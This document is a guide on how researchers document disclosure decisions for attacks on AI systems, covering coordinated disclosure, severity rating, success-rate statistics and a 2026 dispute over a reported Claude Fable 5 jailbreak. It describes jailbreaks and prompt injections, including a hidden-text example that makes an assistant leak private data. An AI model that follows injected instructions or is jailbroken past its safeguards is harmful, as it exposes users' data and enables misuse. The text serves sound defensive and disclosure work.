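# Documenting disclosure decisions for attack research on AI systems

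## Disclosure of attacks on AI systems: the basic choices

Attack research on AI systems finds or demonstrates ways to make an AI system break its security or safety rules. University groups, security companies, hobbyists and the AI companies' own staff all do it. The purpose is usually defensive, since nobody can repair a weakness they don't know about. But a finding that helps a vendor (the company or project that develops or operates the system, also called a provider) repair its product can also help somebody else abuse it. Anyone who makes such a finding therefore has to decide who should learn of it.

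A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block. For example, it might get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison when the chatbot would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the AI system follows instructions contained in material it reads. A seller might hide a line of text on a product page that makes a shopping assistant recommend that product over better ones. An extraction attack obtains information the vendor meant to keep inside the model, such as a stranger's phone number from the training data.

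A group that discovers an attack on an AI system must decide how serious the finding is, what to release (a general warning, a full paper, the working prompts, the code), whom to notify, and when to publish. These decisions affect one another. A group that will withhold its working prompts can reasonably publish sooner than one that will publish them, and a finding that affects five vendors takes longer to report than one that affects a single vendor.

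The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reduces the process further, to two questions. Participants keep asking what they should do with the knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when. They stop once the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". Repeating the questions matters because a new fact, such as a sign that criminals already use the attack, can reopen a decision that seemed settled.

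### Full, coordinated and non-disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing everything, including a working demonstration, sometimes without warning the vendor. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* argues for it on the grounds that users learn the full extent of the problem and can press the vendor to act or buy something else, and that other researchers can reproduce the result, which a less detailed account may not allow. But attackers can read the same details, and users may have little to defend themselves with until a fix exists.

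Non-disclosure keeps the finding private, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a researcher to reveal it without consent. Some vendors want this to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some researchers want it because they hope attackers will never notice the weakness. The CERT guide gives a reason to doubt that they won't: "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." It is hard to say how often attackers do, because, as CERT/CC points out, undisclosed cases are hidden and data on their outcomes are scarce.

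Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor privately first and publishing after a fix or after an agreed or announced period. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, an older page, reserves the term for cases in which the researcher and vendor negotiate the date, and uses "responsible" disclosure for cases in which the researcher sets the date and expects the vendor to adapt. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a guide for vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The guide uses the term more broadly, for both fixed and negotiated periods.

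Coordination determines whom to tell first and roughly when to publish, but not how much to publish. The parties usually choose limited disclosure, which gives users enough information to protect themselves but withholds the working demonstration. They can also publish everything once a fix is in place. If the researcher and vendor cannot agree on a date, the case can end in full disclosure, and that possibility gives the researcher some leverage over a slow vendor.

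CERT/CC regards coordination as the best balance, as would be expected of a coordinating body. It argues that the public deserves to know about flaws and how vendors handle them, but that publishing quickly without a remedy exposes the public to attack. CERT/CC acknowledges that the security community disagrees, sometimes strongly, about how to disclose flaws properly, and says in its guide that many of these controversies have no single right answer.

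CERT/CC was created in response to a failure to coordinate. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, brought down large parts of the early internet. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, describes the reaction as isolated and uncoordinated, with much duplicated effort and conflicting solutions. A memo to the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then recommended a national team with staff on duty around the clock. According to Communications of the ACM, this led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team on 14 November at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

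Written procedures for disclosure developed slowly. CERT/CC's list of process models begins with a 2002 proposal by Christey and Wysopal and a 2004 framework from the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 30111, on handling vulnerabilities, in 2013 and ISO/IEC 29147, on disclosing them, in 2014.

The two standards cover different parts of the vendor's work. The current edition of 29147, ISO/IEC (2018), covers receiving reports and publishing information about the remedy. The current edition of 30111, ISO/IEC (2019), covers the steps in between, processing and repairing the reported problem. Both address vendors, so a researcher can learn from them what to expect of a competent vendor but will find less about the researcher's own choices. That may change a little, because ISO/IEC have a working draft of a third edition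 of 30111 that applies to "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities".

Governments have made parts of disclosure practice mandatory. According to CISA and its partners, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers operating in the European Union to maintain a disclosure policy. A US directive requires the same of federal civilian agencies.

### Programmes, promises and embargoes

A disclosure programme is a vendor's published rules and channel for receiving reports. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for reports. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* explains that bounties often take the form of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that rewards compliance. A researcher who speaks early loses the reward and, under some bounties, can also lose the vendor's promise not to pursue legal claims. A group that accepts a bounty may therefore give up its say over publication, so it should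 read the terms first. CISA and its partners advise vendors to avoid blanket restrictions of this kind.

Safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take action against researchers who follow its rules. Under the sample clause in the same guide, the vendor treats good-faith research under its policy as authorised, agrees not to take legal action, and will make that authorisation known if a third party sues. Attack researchers particularly need this protection. Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that AI providers' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and either phrase, read broadly, could cover ordinary testing. The promise binds only the vendor that makes it, so a group that tests several vendors' products has to check each vendor's rules.

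An embargo is the period in which those who know of a finding keep it from the public. CERT/CC treat it as an informal agreement among equals and distinguish it sharply from an NDA. A participant may refuse or leave an embargo, but others may then be less willing to cooperate with them next time. When an embargo ends, participants may publish but do not have to. Embargoes fail more often when they are longer or involve more people, so CERT/CC want each one to be short, to have a definite end, and to include only the participants needed for the repair.

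When several vendors are involved, or when the researcher and vendor have fallen out, a third-party coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA can pass the report to all affected vendors and help settle the publication date. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the aim that the agency, the vendors and the reporter all disclose at the same time, so that no vendor's customers learn of the danger from another vendor's announcement.

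### What changes when the flaw is in a model

These arrangements developed in software security, where a typical vulnerability is a fault in code that one vendor maintains. A researcher can usually reproduce the fault by repeating the same steps, and the vendor fixes it with a patch. Flaws in models differ in several ways, each of which makes at least one of the four decisions harder.

Conventional programs follow instructions that people wrote. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes AI systems as operating instead on probabilistic rules learned from large quantities of data. The same prompt can therefore succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a finding that an attack works is incomplete without a success rate.

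Suppose an attack succeeds in one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent. A vendor's engineer who tries it three times has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of seeing only failures, and may well close the report as impossible to reproduce. An attacker who tries it twenty times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. This is why Longpre and Appel recommend that reports on a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts.

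The rate is also specific to a version and setting. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a common reporting system for AI flaws, points out that the name "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers need those details to fix a flaw, but most of the reporting forms the paper surveys have no separate fields for them.

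An attack on one model may also work on many others. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Ruth Appel attributes this to similarities in the models' training data or architectures. Software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, and ISO/IEC already call coordination especially important when a flaw affects multiple vendors. But a faulty component generally has a maker who can correct it at the source, while no single maker can do that for a weakness that two separately trained models happen to share.

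CERT/CC faced an extreme case, a weakness in all classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard method. The method's inventors could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the developers who used it. CERT/CC concluded that the usual approach, in which the vendor is best suited to fix the problem, may not suit some AI flaws.

In less extreme cases the vendors are known, and the researcher has to contact them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Reporting a flaw widely may still not get it fixed. Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and colleagues reported a flaw in various commercial language-processing models but received little response, and most of the providers did not fix it at the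 time. Publication then becomes difficult, because a paper about the one product whose vendor has acted may show attackers how to exploit the others. Longpre and Appel propose a dedicated coordination centre for AI flaws for this reason, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) sketches how such centres could work, with developers and agencies subscribing to tags for the models or kinds of impact that concern them.

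Piao and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model can be "patched". Programmers can often fix software by replacing the faulty lines, but a model has no such lines, so the vendor trains it further or puts a filter around it. These measures often lower an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. If an update cuts the rate from one attempt in two to one in twenty, an attacker with twenty independent attempts would still have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A researcher and a vendor can disagree in good faith about whether such an update is enough to end the embargo, so it is better for them to agree on a test before the update.

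Even a good fix for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, may not reach the people who need it. CERT/CC observe that companies that deliver software as an online service can often repair it quickly for most customers, while makers of connected devices may have to replace the hardware. A model that runs only on its vendor's servers resembles the online service. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but cannot recall or patch the copies already downloaded, and may not know who has them. Even a long embargo cannot guarantee that those copies will be repaired. It can still give companies that build products on the model time to add their own defences, which is a reason to consider notifying them as well as the developer.

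Finally, vendors dispute whether some findings are vulnerabilities. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's refusal to discuss poisons counts as such a policy. Piao and colleagues describe two views. One is that AI vulnerabilities may be special because they exploit learned rules and generative abilities that traditional threat models leave out. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it goes through a database query or a prompt.

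The outcome view seems right for prompt injections and extraction attacks that expose private data. It is much less helpful for jailbreaks, which often involve no data leak or account break-in, and where any harm comes from what a person later does with the text. Vendors tend to make a similar distinction in their scope rules, where jailbreaks are among the most common exclusions.

Longpre and colleagues use the broader term "flaws", which includes violations of safety policies and other undesirable effects of use. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine-learning models need their own disclosure process. The broader term is useful, but it does not oblige any vendor to accept a report. A group whose jailbreak falls outside every programme still has to make the same four decisions, with less help.

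### The disclosure record

Shayne Longpre told Stanford HAI that, in practice, people either email AI flaws discreetly to the developer and never see them again, or broadcast them on social media. Neither habit leaves much record of why the researcher chose it. A disclosure record is a dated file where a group records what it found, what it decided to release, whom it told, when, and why. It starts with the systems and versions the group tested, the dates, and the number of attempts and successes. The group then adds a severity rating, which is a score or band for how much harm the finding could do and how easily, and explains the rating. It also records its release decision for each item, such as the paper, prompts, code and data. The file lists the vendors and coordinators the group notified, with a log of messages and replies, and any terms it accepted, such as an embargo, bounty conditions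 or an NDA. It also includes the publication date, the reason for it and any later change, along with the disclosure statement, which is the short public account of these decisions that appears in the paper or post. Each decision is recorded with its date and the name of the person who made it.

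## Why a written record supports accountability

Keeping a disclosure record takes work, and a group will already have its paper and emails. The case for a record starts with the uncertainty in disclosure decisions. A group that has found an attack doesn't know whether somebody else has found it too, whether the vendor will fix it, or how much damage an attacker could do with the published details. It still has to decide, often within weeks, and its estimates may turn out badly wrong.

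The reasons for publishing or withholding attack details usually stay private. Outsiders see a paper without its prompts, or a blog post with everything in it, and can only guess at the motive. A paper without its prompts would look the same whether the group withheld them to protect the public, to keep a lead over other researchers, or because a bounty contract forbids publication.

People who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If a group estimates a 10% chance that criminals will exploit its finding during the embargo, and they do exploit it, the estimate may still have been sound. A group that makes ten independent decisions, each with a 10% risk, has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one go wrong. One bad outcome therefore doesn't show whether a group was careless or just unlucky.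 To judge that, an observer needs a source that the group did not revise afterwards, showing what it knew and why it thought the risk was acceptable. The members' memories are a poor source because hindsight affects them too.

A dated record lets others check a disclosure decision, though how much they can check depends on who they are. Colleagues inside the group can check the most. They can rerun the tests, read the vendor's replies and object before the decision takes effect, but they may share the assumptions that most need questioning. A vendor can try to reproduce the attack on its own product and compare the message log with its own copy, but it usually can't verify what the group found on a competitor's model.

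Peer reviewers can check whether the recorded reasons support the disclosure decision and whether the dates are consistent. They often can't repeat the attack, because the vendor may have changed the model since the tests. Officials may know things the research group doesn't, such as whether criminals already use the method, and they can compare records from several groups and vendors. But they may have little time and few technical staff, and they depend on what others choose to give them. Neither reviewers nor officials can tell from the record alone whether the group sincerely held the reasons it wrote down.

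### A government precedent

The US government has kept records of disclosure decisions for years. An agency that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software can tell the vendor so that it can be repaired, or keep the flaw secret for use in intelligence and law enforcement. Agencies make that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which the Obama administration established. According to The Washington Times (2017), the White House first explained the process publicly on 15 November 2017, when it released an unclassified charter.

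The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosing a flaw the default unless the government has "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. It sets out four groups of considerations. The defensive ones include how widely the product is used, how likely attackers are to discover the flaw, and whether users would install a fix if the vendor made one. Agencies weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. They also consider the government's relations with industry and with international partners.

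An agency that submits a flaw describes it, names the vulnerable products and recommends disclosure or restriction. Other agencies with a stake agree or object, and an interagency board considers the disagreements. The National Security Agency (NSA) acts as secretariat and keeps the records. If the board withholds a flaw, it must reconsider that decision every year, checking whether the original reasons still hold given what has happened since. The secretariat also writes an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, which the government may pass to Congress.

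Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said the release of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process charter aimed for "improved transparency" and accountability for the people who run the process, according to Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017). Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* also attributes the release to criticism that the government was exploiting flaws instead of reporting them, and to allegations that attackers had used flaws it withheld. New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), from a think tank that had campaigned for reform, welcomed the documents but still called the process "highly secretive".

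The charter addressed only part of that criticism. Anyone can now read and judge the criteria, but the case records remain classified, so the public can't check whether the agencies applied the criteria to a particular flaw. The NSA also has a stake in the outcome because it uses undisclosed flaws in its own operations. A research group can follow the charter's example by writing its criteria before it has a finding to apply them to. It can also keep individual records confidential, provided that someone without a stake in the decision can read them.

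### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, officials acted on a report about an AI model, but almost nobody outside the dispute could read the report. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to vetted partners for defensive work.

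Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and documented what they considered a jailbreak. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

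On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. A little after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. The company would need a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The rule also covered its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

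The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations on 26 June. Its letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited "significant progress" in the talks and appropriate safeguards but gave little detail on either. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

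The participants' accounts of those days conflict. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat.

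Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether Amazon started the testing on its own initiative or at the White House's request. The difference matters for judging Amazon's conduct, because answering a government's question is different from volunteering a warning about a business partner's product. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with officials. A dated note of who asked for the tests would settle the question.

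### Was it a jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the ISO/IEC disclosure standards, read the report because Anthropic sent it to her privately. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had worked with code containing flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. In her view, the model had done ordinary defensive work and nobody had bypassed its guardrails.

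Moussouris's experience makes her summary of the report valuable evidence, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). However, Anthropic chose her as the reader, and nobody else could check her summary against the report. By Techzine's count, more than a hundred security experts signed an open letter against the controls. In the letter, which CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes, they argue that models of this class are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Their opinion of the models in general is informed, but it adds little about the report itself because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues had not yet read it.

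Anthropic took a position between Moussouris's and the government's. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a potential jailbreak that was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) added that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

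The later post also explains why the parties disagreed about whether the same behaviour was a jailbreak. Anthropic had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. By its account, the Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards only within that margin. They found a jailbreak if the word means any way of obtaining output that the vendor has set its safeguards to block. The available evidence suggests they did not find one under a narrower definition, which also requires the output to give an attacker something useful that other tools don't. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but they published no evidence that would let others test the claim.

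### What a checkable assessment would have changed

A short, dated assessment sent to officials with Amazon's report on 11 June would have listed the versions tested, the number of attempts, the outputs obtained and the results of the same tests on weaker models. Officials could then have asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to repeat the comparison. Instead, on 12 June they had only Anthropic's word that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do as much, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer.

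A result that a weaker model can reproduce gives attackers little they didn't already have, but the comparison would not have shown whether the same bypass also worked on harder tasks that only Fable 5 can do. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and on that view a trivial demonstration could still point to a serious weakness. A useful assessment would state whether the researchers tried harder tasks and what happened. Anthropic later concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. It also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

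Even a thorough assessment might not have stopped the order. Herrera and Nolan describe months of hostility over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and distrust over which foreign organisations had access to Mythos. They cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The law also allowed the government to move quickly. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that this kind of letter needed no interagency review. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). If so, better notes from Amazon might have made little difference.

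An agreed set of test results could have shortened the dispute, in which Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the report and its evidence. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, because neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act.

A government record would also have helped Congress. On 18 June, four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same capability, and when and through what channel officials first raised their concern with the developer. They also asked whether officials had first requested a voluntary pause, and what criteria would lead them to lift the controls. Most of these questions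 concern dates, names and reasons that someone could have recorded at the time. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons and legal basis. The public knew less about this decision than about the VEP, whose criteria are public.

### Objections

A written record can become evidence in a lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars' warning that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks, because a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A vendor that fears this has a reason to leave a jailbreak report unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer some evidence that AI companies worry about liability, such as OpenAI's testimony for a bill limiting it, though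 OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. They don't show that any vendor ignored a report for this reason.

Researchers run a different risk, because a careful log of their attempts could serve as evidence of each breach if the tests broke the vendor's terms and no safe harbour covers them.

Staying silent about a warning does little to protect a vendor, because the researcher still has the dated message, and a court may well take a worse view of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated it. The record can also help researchers by showing that they limited their tests, took no user data and reported promptly. That may not be enough to protect an independent researcher without a lawyer. Leaving tests out of the record doesn't change the fact that they took place, so it is better for researchers to read the terms and take legal advice before testing begins. An NDA may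 also stop researchers from showing the record to the officials or other vendors who most need it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want such contracts to allow disclosure to both.

Records can also leak. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recounts that the VEP charter followed a leak in which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released secret NSA attack tools. Attackers later used stolen tools of this kind on a large scale. The danger came from working tools, which a disclosure record doesn't need to contain. A research group can keep its prompts and code in secure storage, which a later section covers, and refer to them in the record by a label. Some risk remains, because a thief could use the record to identify products that haven't been repaired.

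People can write a record to justify a choice they have already made. A group that wants the publicity of an early paper can easily find public-spirited reasons for publishing early. Dates help only if the group writes its reasons before it acts and keeps old entries when it changes its mind. It can also send each entry, or a cryptographic hash of it (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text), to someone outside the group on the same day. This proves that the text existed by then, though not that the group believed it. An entry gives a sceptical reader more to test if it names the best alternative, explains why the group rejected it and states what evidence would reverse the decision. If that evidence later arrives and the group carries on, the reader has good grounds to doubt the original reasons.

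Keeping records takes time that a small group may prefer to spend on research. The group needs much of the content anyway, since a vendor will ask for the version, the dates and the success rate. The extra work is mostly writing down the reasons, which takes only a few sentences for a minor finding. In an emergency, the group should warn the people at risk first, then complete the file and mark which entries it wrote late. Officials had about a day between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, which was enough time for a page of dated notes, though probably not for a full evaluation.

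## Assessing the finding and rating its severity

A group needs to judge how severe its finding is before it can sensibly decide what to release, whom to warn or how long to wait. The assessment records that judgement and the evidence for it. It helps to keep the test results, which others can check by repeating the tests, separate from the judgement of how much harm the finding could do. Two people can agree on every result and still disagree about the harm, and mixing the two in the record makes it hard to see where they disagree.

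### Describing the tests

The group begins the description by recording, for each system, the product, the model version, how it accessed the model and the date of every session. Vendors often update hosted models, sometimes without notice, so the date may be the only clue to which version the group tested. Open-weight models are easier to document because the group can record a hash of the downloaded files. Anyone with the same files can then rerun the test years later, after the commercial versions are gone.

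Settings matter as much as versions. They include the developer's standing instructions to the model, the temperature (how random its output is), any memory of earlier conversations, and the tools and data it can use. A prompt injection that leaks private mail from an assistant connected to a mailbox may achieve nothing against the same model when it can see only one document.

The group also has to define success, preferably before it starts counting. In the tests described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. A lower threshold could have produced a higher count from the same outputs. For a data leak, the group has to decide whether an attempt succeeds when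 the assistant tries to send the data or only when the data arrive.

### Why the number of attempts belongs in the record

In the invented example, a university group finds that text hidden in a shared document can make AI assistants leak a user's private data. On vendor A's product the attack works in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30%. Forty attempts is a small sample, and the true rate could be quite a bit higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, is

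(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 40 it comes to 0.318 ± 0.137, or about 18% to 45%.

Suppose vendor A's engineer tries the attack five times. If the true rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the engineer sees no success with probability 0.7⁵, about 17%. At the ends of the interval, that probability is about 37% and 5%. The group can state the rate and suggest how many attempts to make, so that the engineer doesn't give up too early. Nine attempts give at least a 95% chance of one or more successes if the true rate is 30%, and 16 attempts do so if it is 18%.

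These calculations all require the number of attempts, which was 40. "We made the assistant leak data 12 times" could describe 12 attempts or 400, and with 400 the rate would be 3%. Reporting only "30%" is little better, because 3 successes in 10 attempts also make 30%, with an interval from about 11% to 60%. The number of attempts matters for failures too. If the group tries another vendor's product five times and never succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 43%, so five failures are a poor reason not to warn that vendor.

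All this arithmetic assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success. Suppose the invented group used four different documents, ten times each, and one document accounted for ten of the twelve successes. The other three worked in 2 of 30 attempts. An engineer who tried one of those three five times would have about a 71% chance of failing every time, so the group should record the count for each document. It should also record the variants it dropped. A group that tries twenty wordings and reports only the best one will usually overstate how well that wording works, because some of its lead is luck. New attempts with the chosen wording give a more accurate estimate.

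Published rates often use a different unit. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker that covers prompt injection and other hazards. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time "within 15 attacks". If attempts are independent, vendor A's 30% per attempt means a 99.5% chance of success within 15 attempts, while Nemotron's 94.3% within 15 attempts means only about 17% per attempt. The attacks differ, so this doesn't show that vendor A's product is weaker than Nvidia's model, but a reader who compared only 30% with 94.3% could easily conclude that it is stronger.

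The search method also affects the result. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and the expert-guided attacks brought the total to 448. Neither method found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That null result is informative because FAR.AI published its attack counts and costs. Finding one universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5, whereas more than $14,200 of searching found none on those two models.

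### What an attacker gains

The test results show how likely an attack is to work. To judge the harm, a reader also needs to know what the attack would let someone do that they couldn't do before. The group should name the tools it compared against (search engines, public attack software, other models), run the same task on them where it safely can, and date the comparison. The argument in the Fable 5 dispute depended on this comparison.

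Anthropic has since published the categories it uses to decide which cybersecurity requests Fable 5 should refuse, which help describe what a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic prohibits building ransomware. It treats writing exploits as high-risk dual use, because professional testers and criminals both do it every day. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and debugging is benign. Fable 5 has a wide safety margin, so getting past a block is weak evidence of harm until the reader knows which category the output belonged to.

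Two kinds of attacker skill deserve separate entries because a jailbreak can require a lot of one and almost none of the other. The first is skill in the harmful task itself. If a jailbroken model produces twenty candidate exploits and only an expert can pick out the two that work, a novice has gained little. The second is skill in using language models, which determines whether someone with instructions for the jailbreak can get it to work.

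It can be hard to tell whether a technique is already public. FAR.AI built its attacks by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques, but the effective combinations were not public. The group should record where it searched, the date of the search, and the closest match it found.

The next factor is who could be harmed and whether they can protect themselves. In the invented example, the victims are users whose assistants read a document from someone else. They may never see the hidden text, but if warned, they could disconnect the assistant from their private files. Their ability to do this directly affects how soon to publish a general warning.

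Finally, the assessors sign the assessment and disclose any interest they have in the result. A researcher hoping for a bounty or publicity has a reason to rate the finding high, while a vendor's employee has a reason to rate it low. A second person can rate the finding before seeing the first rating, which takes about an hour and shows which judgements the evidence doesn't settle.

### A form to start from

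Groups can base some of this on an existing system. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents the working demonstration of FLARE-AI, a common reporting system that grew out of two years of work on how outsiders should report AI flaws. Its form opens with three questions that classify the problem, so reporters don't have to know whether they have a "vulnerability" or an "incident". Six fields are required, and up to 30 optional ones appear only if they are relevant to the case. The form produces a machine-readable file that a reporter can send to several developers, coordinators and databases.

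The few required fields suit a member of the public who has seen something go wrong. A research group should fill in as many of the optional fields as it can, because it has the details and the vendor will probably ask for them. It should also keep its full assessment, even where a vendor's form has no space for much of it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, and most of that work is copying if the group has already written the assessment.

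An early question is whether the finding involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing it can be a crime whatever the reason, so FLARE-AI doesn't accept it and directs reporters to the authorities. A group whose tests might produce such material needs legal advice before running them, and shouldn't save every output as it usually would.

FLARE-AI's developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people who receive reports at Anthropic and Google. This is decent evidence that the form's fields are the ones recipients want. We still don't know whether the form makes recipients act faster, and Longpre and colleagues say they have not yet measured its effect on triage, the sorting of reports by urgency.

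### Two scales for cyber jailbreaks

The usual model for a severity rating is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Two similar systems have recently been proposed for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after the Fable 5 episode. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, raters may not lower the provisional level, but they may raise it, for instance when the jailbreak has already produced a serious new vulnerability in widely used software, when no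 fix is likely soon, or when it combines dangerously with another open finding.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Raters score four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The sum leads to a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the result.

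| What the rater scores | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0: nothing beyond existing models and tools. 3: about what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability. Higher: more targets, tasks or kinds of attack | 0: one action or target. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
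| Ease of weaponisation or deployment | Low: skilled prompting and many retries. High: works on the first or second try | 0: an expert must steer it. 3: a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
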